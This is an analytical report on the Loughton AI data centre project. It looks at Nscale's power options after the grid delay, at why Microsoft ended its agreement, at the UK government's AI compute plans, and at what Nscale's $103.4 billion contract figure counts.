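**Gas engines** are the most familiar choice. They resemble very large car engines, and a site can install several so that it keeps running when one stops. To supply 50 MW all year, they would burn about 1,040 gigawatt-hours of gas. If gas cost £30 per megawatt-hour, the fuel would cost around £31 million a year. The engines would emit about 210,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, almost four times the emissions from the same amount of average British grid electricity.

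In England, a gas power station of more than 50 MW needs development consent from the government, which commonly takes over two years including preparation. A smaller one can use the ordinary planning system. A plant for Loughton's first phase would be close to this threshold, and spare engines to cover breakdowns would take it over. A plant for the full 90 MW would also exceed it.

The developer of the SDC M40 Campus, a much bigger scheme on a purpose-built site, proposes a gas plant of about 270 to 350 MW beside its data centre. Its *Request Document SDC M40 Campus Section 35 Direction* describes an existing pipeline on the site that could deliver up to about 900 MW of gas, roughly what such a plant would burn at full power. Loughton's first phase would need about 120 MW of gas, enough to require a substantial pipe. It is unclear whether one runs close to Langston Road, and laying a new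 one through a built-up area could take a year or more.

Air pollution would be the hardest local problem. Engines produce nitrogen oxides, and nitrogen from traffic fumes is already damaging Epping Forest, one of the most strictly protected habitats in England. This damage caused years of difficulty for the district's development plan. Anyone building a gas plant in Loughton would have to show that it would not make the damage worse, and the campaigners already fighting the data centre would have a strong argument against it.

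Fuel cells would avoid most of that pollution, which may be why Nscale approached Bloom Energy. Bloom's solid oxide fuel cells pass natural gas and air over a hot ceramic material and produce electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning the gas. Data Centre Review reports that Bloom already has equipment at a data centre in Manchester and a deal to supply 19 sites of the data centre company Equinix.

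Data Centre Review also writes that the cells work without the emissions typically associated with burning the fuel. This is true of nitrogen oxides but misleading about carbon dioxide, because the cells still release the carbon in the gas as carbon dioxide, about 165,000 tonnes a year for 50 MW. That is about three times as much as from the grid, but a fifth less than from engines, because fuel cells get more electricity from each unit of gas.

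Bloom can make and install its fuel cells within months, much faster than National Grid can build a substation, but the planning application and the gas pipe would take longer than the cells. Fitting the cells on the site would also be difficult, because the yard is small and Nscale has already enlarged the building. Cost is less of an obstacle. Even at £150 million, the cells would make up less than 8% of a £2 billion project, and Nscale could move them to another site or sell them once the grid connection arrived. Fuel cells look like the most practical option for a site with little or no grid power. However, talks had begun by July and no order had been announced by October, and the need for planning consent and a gas pipe would have made it hard to open the data centre in 2027.

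**Batteries** cannot replace a missing supply, because they only store electricity. Supplying 50 MW for a day would take 1,200 megawatt-hours of storage, six times as much as the installation in the table holds. Batteries are useful where the network has spare power at night but not in the early evening, because they could charge overnight and supply the data centre during the peak.

**A curtailable connection** works on the same principle. The operator connects the site before finishing the reinforcement, and the customer agrees to cut its demand when the network is under strain. Based on NESO's figures, there seems to be some spare capacity to share. NESO expects data centres to use just over 20 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 2.3 GW, from connections of 5.2 GW, so the network would have to reserve more than twice the power they used on average.

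AI computing is fairly well suited to this because a training run can slow down for an hour and catch up later. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* describes a test with Nvidia, the neocloud Nebius and others on a cluster of 96 Nvidia chips. Software cut the cluster's electricity use by more than a third in under a minute without disrupting critical work. Loughton would have 240 times as many chips. A cut of a third there would free about 17 MW, but the site would still need 33 MW when the grid was under most strain.

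The trial is encouraging, but it tested brief reductions in demand on a small cluster. Customers who use a cloud service to answer questions from the public cannot wait until the evening peak has passed. Nscale would have to find a tenant who accepted interruptions, probably for a lower rent, or keep enough batteries and generators to cover them.

The best plan for Loughton may be to combine grid power with fuel cells. If UK Power Networks could supply 20 MW early, fuel cells could provide the other 30 MW of the first phase. The fuel cell plant would then stay under the 50 MW planning threshold even with spare units, and Nscale would use less gas. This depends on how much power the local network can spare before the 2030s, and on finding a customer willing to pay for computing that would probably cost more than at a site with a full grid connection.

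## Microsoft's agreement and how it could end

Nscale had promised Microsoft about 23,000 working chips at Loughton from early 2027. Once the grid connection was delayed until the 2030s, Nscale could not keep that promise without another source of power. Neither company explained in October how the agreement had ended, but Microsoft's contracts with other neoclouds give some idea of the rights it probably had.

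### What Microsoft agreed to rent

Microsoft and Nscale announced the Loughton project in mid-September 2025, around the time of President Trump's state visit to Britain. In the same weeks, a joint venture between Nscale and Aker agreed to supply Microsoft from Narvik. On 15 October, Nscale (2025) announced additional sites in Texas and Portugal, put the total at about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, and gave the following plans.

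| Site | GB300 GPUs | First delivery | Who provides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines, Portugal | about 12,600 | First quarter of 2026 | Start Campus, a data centre developer |
| Texas | about 104,000 | Third quarter of 2026, in phases | Ionic Digital, which leases it to Nscale |
| Loughton | about 23,000 | First quarter of 2027 | Nscale |
| Narvik, Norway | about 52,000 | No date in the announcement | The joint venture with Aker |

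These add up to about 191,600, so Nscale must have included Loughton to reach its round figure of 200,000. Computer Weekly described Loughton as a separate deal on top of the 200,000, which would make the total too high.

Nscale did not publish a price. The contract was worth up to $24 billion, according to CNBC and the Financial Times, whose figure appears in SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025). If that figure covers all four sites at the same price per chip, Loughton's share was about $2.9 billion. Estimates for two of the other sites suggest slightly less. Sacra puts Texas at up to $14 billion, and Aker valued the Narvik agreement at about $6.2 billion when it was signed. Subtracting both from $24 billion leaves $3.8 billion for Portugal and Loughton, and Loughton's share of that by chip count would be about $2.5 billion.

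Both estimates may be too high, because "up to" figures often include capacity that the customer can take but doesn't have to. Optional and committed capacity are easily confused. Nscale's own announcement, for example, originally said that Microsoft held an option on a further 700 MW in Texas from late 2027, but Nscale later withdrew that statement as incorrect. The correction is dated 5 November 2026, but it already appears in a copy of the page from February 2026, so Nscale probably made it in November 2025.

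Microsoft has since signed more agreements with Nscale. By September 2026 they totalled about $43.8 billion and ran until 2033, according to 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026), an article on the prospectus. Loughton's $2.5 billion to $2.9 billion equals about 6% of that total.

### The terms at Loughton

It is unclear how firm Microsoft's commitment to Loughton was at first. In October 2025 Nscale wrote that the Narvik venture had "signed a multi-year agreement", but for Loughton it referred only to "plans" that the companies had announced in September. The difference may be just loose drafting, or Microsoft may not yet have signed a final contract for Loughton. Some kind of agreement existed by October 2026, since the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had terminated it.

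Nscale would probably have owned the chips, or leased them from a lender. Briefly's *Missing money, shipped chips and a 350,000% profit* quotes the Guardian's investigation of British AI investments, which also describes the data centre companies as buying the chips themselves. Ownership matters because AI chips lose value quickly. Microsoft would have paid to use the Loughton chips for a fixed number of years, after which Nscale would have had to find another use for them.

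Rent would normally start once the customer has tested and accepted the chips, often in batches. At Loughton that would have been early 2027 at the earliest. Some customers also prepay part of the price to help the neocloud buy equipment. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to prepay 20% of a $9.7 billion contract with the neocloud IREN. There is no sign that it prepaid anything for Loughton. If it did, the companies would have had to settle who kept the money.

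Nscale did not announce how long the Loughton contract would last, but five or six years is a reasonable guess. Its contracts average 5.7 years, according to documents described in The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*, and the original Narvik agreement was for five years. If so, Microsoft would have paid about $440 million to $580 million a year for Loughton.

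A contract of that length starting in early 2027 would have ended in 2032. Loughton may not have enough grid power until the early to mid-2030s, according to a summary of a Register article in Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026). The contract could therefore have ended before the site had enough electricity. Microsoft and Nscale could have delayed the start date, but that would in effect have been a new contract for the 2030s.

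### How these contracts usually treat delay

*Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Nscale's Form S-1, the registration document it filed on 18 September, includes the terms of its largest customer contracts. Loughton was one of its smaller contracts. Companies may black out details in contracts they file with the SEC if those details are commercially sensitive and not material to investors, and they often remove delivery penalties. The steps below are general practice in contracts for data centres and rented computing, and the Loughton terms may have been different.

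A contract normally sets a delivery date for each site or batch of chips. It may also set earlier milestones, such as planning permission, a firm grid offer or the start of construction, so that the customer learns of a problem before the delivery date.

If the supplier is late, the parties first have to decide whether it has an excuse. Contracts usually give the supplier extra time for events outside its control, such as floods or wars. A late grid connection is harder to classify. Nscale could argue that it does not control National Grid's building programme. Microsoft could reply that Nscale chose the site, described it as able to support 50 MW and was much better placed to check. Parties often compromise by excusing such a delay for a limited time, perhaps six months.

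A grace period of weeks or months may follow, during which the supplier owes nothing. After that, the customer usually earns credits against its future rent for each day of delay, up to a limit. Credits work well for short delays but are worthless if the supplier never delivers, because there is no rent to deduct them from. A careful customer therefore also asks for cash compensation or the right to leave.

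The right to leave normally begins on a later cut-off date, often called the longstop date. Suppose the delivery date was 31 March 2027, followed by two months' grace and then six months of credits. Microsoft could then have terminated at the end of November 2027, got back any prepayment and rented elsewhere.

Other neoclouds have given Microsoft the right to terminate for late delivery. In September 2025, Nebius announced a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft and disclosed that Microsoft could terminate the affected part if Nebius missed an agreed delivery date and had no alternative capacity to offer. IREN told investors that Microsoft could terminate their contract if IREN failed to deliver on time. Microsoft signed these contracts and Nscale's within about three months, so it probably asked Nscale for similar protection.

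In an earlier case, the Financial Times reported in March 2025 that Microsoft had withdrawn from some agreements with CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, because of delivery problems and missed deadlines. CoreWeave denied that any customer had cancelled a contract. As with Nscale, the report appeared while the company was preparing to list its shares. Microsoft remained CoreWeave's largest customer.

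The dates at Loughton do not quite fit an ordinary termination for late delivery. The chips were due in the first quarter of 2027, but Microsoft had left by mid-October 2026, when Nscale was not yet late. There are three likely explanations:

- Nscale had missed an earlier milestone. It had told reporters that construction would begin by the end of June 2026, and apparently it did not.
- Microsoft did not have to wait. Under English law, if one side makes clear that it cannot perform a contract, the other can often treat the contract as over before the due date. It is not clear that English law governed the agreement.
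- The companies ended it by consent. Nscale knew it could not deliver and may have preferred a quiet exit to a year of argument and penalties.

Microsoft and Nscale seem most likely to have ended the agreement by mutual consent. Both spoke warmly of their relationship afterwards, and neither blamed the other. If Microsoft had accused Nscale of breaking the contract, Nscale would have had more reason to defend itself in public.

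### Who pays for what has been spent

The supplier usually bears its own costs when a customer leaves over a missed delivery. A customer that leaves without such a reason normally has to pay a large fee or most of the remaining rent. Neoclouds call this "take or pay", and lenders rely on it. On the estimates above, the remaining rent at Loughton was the whole $2.5 billion to $2.9 billion, but Microsoft would have owed none of it if the grid delay entitled it to leave.

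Nscale's losses at Loughton are probably small by industry standards, because it had apparently not started the main building. It had paid for the land, drawings, planning work and site surveys, and perhaps part of the grid connection. It may also have ordered transformers and cooling equipment, but it could use many of these at another site. The servers would have been by far the largest cost, at roughly $2.5 billion for the first 50 MW. If Nscale had already bought them with loans at 10%, it would be paying about $250 million a year in interest on machines it could not switch on at Loughton.

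Any chips Nscale ordered would be easy to use elsewhere, since it plans to install Vera Rubin chips at several other sites. Nscale also keeps the land, which is worth less to a data centre operator now that the site won't have power for years. UK Power Networks and National Grid are unlikely to compensate Nscale, because connection agreements usually limit what a network company owes for delays.

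### Why Microsoft left

The grid delay is the best explanation for Microsoft's withdrawal. Nscale pointed to it, and Patrizio wrote that it had made the original schedule unworkable. The timing also fits, since news of the 2030s date was public by 29 September 2026 and the Telegraph reported Microsoft's exit less than three weeks later. Microsoft withdrew only from the site with this problem. It kept its contracts in Norway, even though Dina reported that Nscale's flagship site there is about six months behind schedule. That suggests Microsoft can tolerate a delay of months but not one of several years.

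Still, the grid delay does not fully explain why Microsoft chose to terminate. If it owed no rent until Nscale delivered, it could have kept the agreement at almost no cost and waited to see whether Nscale found another source of power. Terminating makes sense if waiting had disadvantages. Microsoft might have been obliged to take the Loughton capacity whenever it arrived, at a price agreed in 2025. As long as it was committed to 23,000 chips there, it also had less reason to rent the same amount elsewhere.

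Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips roughly every year, and the GB300 dates from 2025. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows by about 30% a year. If this continued from 2027 to 2031, a dollar would buy nearly three times as much, and Microsoft would be badly overpaying at a rent still based on 2025 hardware.

Outdated chips are unlikely to have been a separate reason, though. Nscale had already replaced the GB300 with the newer Vera Rubin in its plans. It could change the chips again, and had no reason to buy any until power was on the way. But the price and number of chips agreed in the contract would be out of date by the 2030s. Microsoft would have wanted to renegotiate both, and might well have preferred to start again once there was a firm date for power.

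Microsoft may instead have needed less computing, but this explanation is less convincing. The best evidence for it comes from West Virginia. In March 2026 Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft had signed a letter of intent to take up to 1.35 GW at its campus there, 27 times the first phase at Loughton. Such letters usually commit neither side to a deal. In August Anthropic agreed to rent about $45 billion of computing from Nscale, also in West Virginia, after Microsoft and Google had both passed on the deal, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). Whether this was the same capacity as in Microsoft's letter is unclear, but Microsoft was evidently not willing to take everything Nscale offered it. It may have needed less, or disliked the price, the dates or the amount of money Nscale still had to raise.

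The evidence on the other side is stronger. The reported value of Microsoft's agreements with Nscale rose from at most $24 billion in October 2025 to about $43.8 billion in September 2026. In April 2026 Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 additional Rubin chips at Narvik in 2027. That is more chips than Nscale had planned for Loughton in the same year, and they are of the same new generation. Microsoft had therefore already secured enough chips to make up for Loughton, which would have made Loughton easier to give up. Nothing suggests that Microsoft intended them as a replacement, since it signed three months before the grid delay became public.

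Microsoft might also have been bargaining. It accounted for about 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to 金融界, and Nscale hoped to raise up to $3 billion from new shareholders as soon as October 2026. Nscale would therefore have had strong reasons to make concessions to avoid a public quarrel with its main customer. Microsoft could have asked for lower prices, earlier delivery at other sites or the right to move the Loughton order to another country.

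Microsoft gave up its leverage over Loughton by terminating the agreement, which makes it less plausible that the exit was a bargaining tactic. The exit also damaged a supplier on which Microsoft depends for tens of billions of dollars of computing. If Nscale finds it harder to borrow as a result, Microsoft could get its chips in Texas and Norway later than planned. A bargaining explanation would be more plausible if Nscale had announced new terms or replacement capacity for Microsoft soon after the exit, but its October statement mentioned neither.

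Microsoft most likely withdrew because the delayed Loughton site could not provide the computing capacity it wanted in 2027, and an order for the 2030s was not worth keeping on terms agreed in 2025.

### Microsoft's results and the timing

News of the exit came less than two weeks before Microsoft's results for July to September, which it reports in late October. Despite the timing, the amounts involved make it unlikely that Microsoft was cutting commitments before it faced investors.

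On 29 October 2025 Microsoft reported capital spending of $34.9 billion for July to September 2025, including leased data centres. Loughton's rent would have been at most about $580 million a year, or 0.4% of that spending at an annual rate. If Microsoft has increased its spending since, the share is smaller. Dropping Loughton would not have changed the July to September 2026 results, because Microsoft owed no rent before the chips were running.

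In 2025 Microsoft's executives were also worried about having too little computing capacity. The finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in October that demand exceeded what Microsoft could supply and that the shortage would last until at least June 2026. Within days the chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that the main problem was now a shortage of buildings close to power, rather than of chips. He said Microsoft could end up with chips in storage that it could not plug in, and the company faced this kind of problem at Loughton a year later.

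These remarks date from a year before the withdrawal, and Microsoft has changed its capacity plans before, as when it dropped data centre leases in early 2025. But its 2026 agreements with Nscale support the same conclusion as the remarks.

Coincidence is enough to explain the date. A company that reports quarterly is within a fortnight of its next results for about eight weeks a year, so a piece of news has roughly a 15% chance of falling in one of those periods. The timing of the Telegraph's story also depended on when its reporters found out. They wrote only that Microsoft had terminated the agreement "recently", which could mean days or weeks earlier.

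Two events in September fit the timing better. Nscale filed its prospectus on 18 September, with a share sale planned for as early as October, and the 2030s forecast became public late that month. A company selling shares has to describe its important contracts accurately to investors, and its lawyers and banks normally check with major customers before the sale. Nscale therefore had good reason to settle the status of Loughton that autumn. This would explain why the agreement ended before the delivery date, although neither company has given this reason.

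## Loughton in Britain's plans for AI computing

At 50 to 90 MW, Loughton would have supplied about 1% of the AI data centre capacity that the British government thinks the country will need by 2030. But it was politically important because ministers had presented it as Britain's largest AI supercomputer, and Microsoft had made it part of a $30 billion investment in the UK. Stargate UK, Nscale's other large British project, had already stalled in April 2026.

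### The 6 GW forecast and the AI Growth Zones

Keir Starmer's Labour government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 and its plan for computing capacity, the *UK Compute Roadmap*, in July. The *UK Compute Roadmap* forecast that Britain would need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times its total data centre capacity in 2025. The government's supporting evidence includes a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that supply could fall 5 GW short by 2030 if the government did nothing.

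The 6 GW figure is a forecast of demand, though journalists usually call it a target, and ministers expected private companies to build nearly all of the capacity. As a result, nobody has promised to deliver it.

The government's own commitment is smaller and firmer, with plans to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030. More than £1 billion of this is for the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that researchers and start-ups can use for free. Its capacity should grow from 21 to 420 exaFLOPS. One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second. Up to another £750 million is for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

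For the private share, the government created AI Growth Zones, areas where it helps developers get power and planning permission. It wanted several sites that could each serve at least 500 MW by 2030, and one of more than 1 GW. By January 2026 it had designated five zones, in Oxfordshire, South Wales, North Wales, the North East and Lanarkshire, according to the infographic for the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Lanarkshire was the latest, as the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone and AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026).

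The UK Government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) calls slow grid connections the "single biggest blocker" for the zones and lists several remedies. Projects in a zone would get priority when another project leaves the connection queue, and network companies could reserve capacity for them at a particular substation. Developers might be allowed to build their own high-voltage lines. From April 2027, data centres in some zones would also get electricity discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. Ministers said the package could cut the wait for power by up to five years.

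Loughton is in none of the five zones. Nscale announced its purchase of the site in the same month the government announced the policy. The priority rules also cover "other strategically important projects", which might have included Loughton, but there is no sign that Nscale received priority. The discounts are meant to draw data centres towards places with surplus wind power, so a site on the edge of London would not have qualified.

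### The state-visit pledges

The government announced the Loughton supercomputer on 16 September 2025, on the eve of President Trump's state visit, together with the Tech Prosperity Deal, a technology agreement between Britain and the United States. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) that the agreement gave little detail and committed neither government to changing its laws or providing specific funding. Most of the attention went to what companies had pledged alongside it.

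Ministers put those pledges at more than £31 billion. The individual sums in the UK Government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* come to about £31.4 billion:

| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion over four years |
| Google | £5 billion over two years |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion by 2030 |
| AI Pathfinder | more than £1 billion |
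| BlackRock | £500 million |
| Scale AI | £39 million over two years |

Microsoft accounts for 70% of the total. The government attributed the £31 billion to American technology firms, but AI Pathfinder is British, and without it the sum falls to about £30.4 billion. Coverage of the visit also includes a figure of £150 billion, which The Star's *OpenAI pauses UK data centre project over regulation, costs* (2026) describes as the inward investment from the visit as a whole.

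Nvidia planned to deploy 120,000 GPUs in Britain with various partners. Nscale was to install up to 60,000 of them, at Loughton and for Stargate UK. Up to half of the plan therefore depended on a company that had been independent for little more than a year.

### Microsoft's $30 billion

Microsoft pledged to spend $30 billion in Britain from 2025 to 2028. Half was capital spending on cloud and AI infrastructure, which Microsoft said would let it build the country's largest supercomputer with Nscale. The other half was for its continuing operations, including the cost of its 6,000 British employees.

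Microsoft would have spent some of this money without the state visit. The Microsoft executive Hugh Milward told MPs that the technology deal had been "helpful in focusing attention" on how to present Microsoft's investments in a more organised way, according to a House of Commons transcript. He described the sum as additional to about £2.5 billion announced some years earlier. But Microsoft would have paid its thousands of British staff anyway, so the $15 billion of capital spending is a better measure of what the pledge added.

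Neither Microsoft nor any minister appears to have said whether the company's $30 billion investment still stands in full. Microsoft said in October only that its decision concerned a single site. In June 2026, a month before the grid delay became public, Hardman, the head of its British business, was still promising in *Building the foundations of the UK's intelligence economy* (2026) that the investment would deliver the Loughton supercomputer.

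Loughton's share of Microsoft's $30 billion pledge depends on how the company counted the lease. If it counted each year's rent, Loughton would have made up $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion of the pledge, or 3% to 4%, based on the earlier estimate of $440 million to $580 million a year for 2027 and 2028. If it counted the whole lease as capital spending when the lease began, as companies often do with long leases, Loughton would have made up $2.5 billion to $2.9 billion of the pledge's $15 billion in capital spending, or 17% to 19%.

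Microsoft could easily spend the money elsewhere in Britain. Even the higher figure equals only about a week of its worldwide capital spending in late 2025. Hardman wrote that Microsoft's own new data centres in Acton, west London, and Newport, south Wales, were nearly complete, and it could fill them with more chips or build others. It could then meet its $30 billion pledge in full without building the supercomputer, its most specific promise. Outsiders would struggle to check the total, because Microsoft's quarterly results do not show what it spends in Britain.

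### Stargate UK

OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK in the same week as the Loughton supercomputer. The project, named after OpenAI's data centre programme in the United States, was mainly meant to run OpenAI's models in Britain for users who needed their data to stay there. One of its sites was to be Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, in the North East growth zone.

OpenAI's commitment was weak from the start, as it had agreed only to explore leasing up to 8,000 Nvidia chips from Nscale in early 2026. That was about a third as many as Microsoft was to have at Loughton. OpenAI said that it might later take 31,000, but Verdict reported that it never went ahead with the lease. In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, which Data Centre Review described as on hold indefinitely. By October AFP was reporting that OpenAI had withdrawn from the partnership. There is no sign that work has resumed.

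OpenAI blamed high energy costs, but these can explain only part of the decision. At Loughton's ratio of power to chips, 8,000 GPUs would need about 17 MW. If electricity cost £100 per megawatt-hour more in Britain than in the United States, which is plausible but on the high side, the extra bill would be around £15 million a year. Servers for that many GPUs would cost about £650 million, or £130 million a year over five years. The extra electricity cost would add roughly a tenth to this, enough to make another country more attractive but hardly enough to make the project impossible. The growth zone discount would have cut the electricity bill by only about £2 million a year.

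OpenAI also wanted predictable copyright rules, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*. In March 2026 the government had dropped a proposal to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. That decision would have mattered to a company planning to train models in Britain, but much less to one that mainly wanted to run existing models there.

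Stargate UK is on hold and Microsoft has withdrawn from Loughton, so neither of the projects behind Nscale's 60,000 British chips has an active customer. Nscale says it is considering other UK sites but has not named any.

### How much Loughton would have added

Loughton's first 50 MW would have met 0.8% of the 6 GW forecast, and the full 90 MW would have met 1.5%. The government wants growth zone sites at least five times as large as the full Loughton scheme.

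Loughton looks bigger compared with Britain's existing data centre capacity. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* estimated in spring 2026 that the country had about 1.59 GW at nearly 190 sites, more than three-quarters of them smaller than 10 MW. Loughton would have added 3% to 6% to that total. These figures are rough because Computer Weekly estimated many buildings' power from their floor area. Other estimates of current capacity go up to 2.4 GW.

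Measuring Loughton in megawatts also understates its computing power. The government's most powerful AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of an older type, each with about 40% of the computing power of a GB300. Loughton's 23,040 GB300s would have had about eleven times Isambard-AI's total. In the units the government uses for the AI Research Resource, Loughton would have had roughly 230 exaFLOPS, more than half of the 420 the government wants by 2030. Researchers can use Isambard-AI for free, whereas Microsoft would have sold Loughton's capacity to its cloud customers.

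The main British projects were at very different stages when companies, ministers and journalists last described them:

| Site | Planned size | State |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 chips | Running since July 2025 |
| Google, Waltham Cross | Not given | Opened in September 2025 |
| Microsoft, Acton and Newport | Not given | Nearly complete in June 2026 |
| National supercomputer, Edinburgh | Not given | Due in 2027 |
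| Nscale, Loughton | 50 MW, later 90 MW | No known customer, and no adequate grid power until the 2030s |
| Stargate UK, Cobalt Park and other sites | Up to 8,000 chips at first | On hold since April 2026 |
| Blyth, Northumberland | 500 MW | Planned, in the North East growth zone |
| Ravenscraig, Lanarkshire | 550 MW | In public consultation in spring 2026 |
| East Havering, London | 600 MW | Planned |
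| Elsham, Lincolnshire | 1 GW | Planned in stages until 2037 |

Computer Weekly calculated that Britain would have 4.9 GW of data centres by 2030 if developers finished every project that already had planning consent and was due by then. Reaching 6 GW would require many more approvals in time for construction to start in 2027. Even then, some of the total would be old buildings unsuited to AI. In 2025 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, also judged that Britain was unlikely to reach 6 GW at the pace it was then building.

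The 4.9 GW forecast is probably too high, because it is based on planning consent and leaves out power supply. Loughton had outline permission and a 2027 opening date, so it would have met Computer Weekly's test. Any other approved site with a late grid connection would inflate the forecast in the same way.

### The government's response

Ministers do not appear to have commented publicly on Microsoft's exit. By then, the politicians most closely linked with the project had less reason to defend it. Starmer, who had called Loughton the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre", was no longer prime minister, BNN Bloomberg noted.

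The Star explained sovereign compute as a country's capacity to develop and control its own AI infrastructure. Loughton would have only partly met that definition. It would have been on British soil with a British owner, but one American company would have supplied the chips and another would have decided who used them.

The closest thing to an official position predates Microsoft's withdrawal. In March 2026 an MP or peer asked whether anyone had signed a formal contract with Nscale to build the Loughton data centre. Narayan (2026) replied in *Nscale* that delivery and commercial plans for a private project were "for the lead private sector investor to confirm". This is correct, since the government was not paying for the building. But it fits poorly with the September announcement, in which ministers cited the same private project as evidence that their technology deal was working, and with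 the investment minister's letter to the council.

When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a government spokesperson said the government was still working with OpenAI and other leading AI companies, and pointed to more than £100 billion of private investment in AI and related infrastructure, according to London Loves Tech. In mid-2026, before Microsoft withdrew from Loughton, a speaker at a House of Commons committee hearing cited Nscale's site as an example of how hard it was to get a grid connection.

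### How firm the pledges were

Critics of the government make two complaints that are hard to reconcile. After OpenAI paused Stargate UK, the shadow chancellor, Mel Stride, blamed economic mismanagement, which implies that bad policy drove away a real investment. Data Centre Review asked whether the project had ever been real, and if it was never likely to happen, energy prices did not drive it away.

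The evidence on Stargate UK supports Data Centre Review's doubts. The government announced a "major deal struck" between Nscale, Nvidia and OpenAI when OpenAI had agreed only to explore a lease. Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI had also labelled its commitments "non-binding" in an earlier partnership with the government.

Loughton was further along in September 2025. It had land, outline permission and a date for its grid connection, though perhaps not yet a final contract with Microsoft. The power supply turned out to be the weakest part of the plan. Ministers could have asked UK Power Networks or National Grid how firm the connection date was before they publicised the project, but there is no public evidence that they did.

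The language of the September announcement also supports the critics. Ministers wrote that £31 billion had been "injected into the UK today", although Microsoft's share was spread over four years and half of it was running costs. The government's totals are also hard to compare, because they cover different periods, probably overlap, and mix promises with money already spent. It counted £44 billion of investment before the state visit, £68 billion pledged between January 2025 and January 2026, £28.2 billion for the growth zones and then the £100 billion it cited in April.

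The case for the government rests partly on timing. A large data centre takes two or three years to build, so few projects announced in September 2025 could have opened by the end of 2026, and their absence is weak evidence against the government's plans. Delays are also common in the industry. Loughton was a small part of the £31 billion total, which would fall by only about 7% even if Microsoft cut its pledge by the full $2.9 billion. The loss is much larger when measured in chips, because half of the 120,000 that Nvidia promised were to go to Nscale's two projects.

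Some of the pledged projects exist. Google opened its data centre at Waltham Cross on the day of the government's announcement, and Microsoft's buildings at Acton and Newport were nearly complete nine months later. But Google had announced Waltham Cross in January 2024, and Microsoft had almost certainly started both buildings before it made the $30 billion pledge. These projects are evidence that American companies will build in Britain, but not that the state visit caused them to. Isambard-AI, which was publicly funded, was on schedule and worth the money, but it had nothing to do with the visit.

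The projects that succeeded were those Google and Microsoft were building for themselves and Isambard-AI, which the government paid for. At Loughton and Stargate UK, a young company had to find the power and raise the money while its customer remained free to leave or had never signed. This pattern comes from only a handful of cases. Ministers gave both kinds of project equal prominence. Their announcements would have been more useful if they had distinguished between buildings under construction, signed contracts and plans still under discussion.

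The government's other defence is that its reforms are under way. In January 2026 it reported that it had met 38 of the action plan's 50 commitments. The trade association techUK welcomed this and singled out progress on planning for computing capacity, designating zones and setting up new institutions, which are mostly preparations. The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) listed moving the zones "from designation to delivery" among the work still to do. When the government published the growth zone package in November 2025, Britain's main technology trade group said the measures did not go far enough, according to Hersey's *UK to offer grid priority, discount electricity to AI Growth Zone* (2025).

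Ministers have also lowered expectations. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in January 2026 that "we shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* This is a sensible aim for a country with expensive electricity and a crowded grid, though it is less ambitious than the talk of an AI superpower around the state visit.

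The reforms to speed up grid connections matter far more than the electricity discount. The discount would save a 50 MW data centre in the North East at most about £6 million a year, while each year's delay in connecting Loughton costs Nscale perhaps half a billion dollars in lost rent. The government has promised to cut waits by up to five years, but in November 2025 much of that still depended on new legislation and on changes to the rules that Ofgem and NESO apply.

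## What the $103.4 billion counts

The $103.4 billion is the amount that, by Nscale's count on 31 August 2026, customers had agreed to pay over the full length of their contracts. Only $2.6 billion of it came from contracts already in service on that date. Anthropic and Microsoft together account for about 85% of the total. The total probably included Microsoft's Loughton agreement, worth around $2.8 billion, slightly more than all the contracts in service combined.

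### What total contract value measures

The $103.4 billion figure appears in the Form S-1 that Nscale (2026) announced on 18 September, where the company calls it "active and contracted" total contract value (TCV). Total contract value is the sum a company expects its customers to pay over the life of their contracts. Active contracts are already in service. For the rest, both sides have signed but Nscale has yet to deliver the computing.

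A deal counts in full as soon as both sides sign, as The Next Web pointed out in August. Nscale signed its contract with Anthropic in August 2026, so all of it could go into a total dated 31 August, but the chips only start to come online in late 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Spread evenly over six years, the contract would bring in about $7.4 billion a year, and the last payments would arrive in the 2030s.

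Revenue is the value of the service a company has already provided. According to the accounts that Rijo reported, Nscale's revenue from the start of 2024 to the end of June 2026 was $193 million, less than 0.2% of the $103.4 billion.

Remaining performance obligations are closer to TCV. They measure work that customers have signed for but the company has not yet delivered. Accounting rules define them, whereas a company can choose how to calculate TCV. The rules leave out extra capacity that a customer has the option to order. They also treat some contracts for dedicated equipment as leases, which companies report separately. Nscale's TCV could therefore be well above its remaining performance obligations, even if every contract is sound.

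The dates would also make the two figures hard to compare. The latest accounts in the prospectus end on 30 June, almost two months before the Anthropic deal, so any figure they give for remaining performance obligations would leave out Nscale's largest contract.

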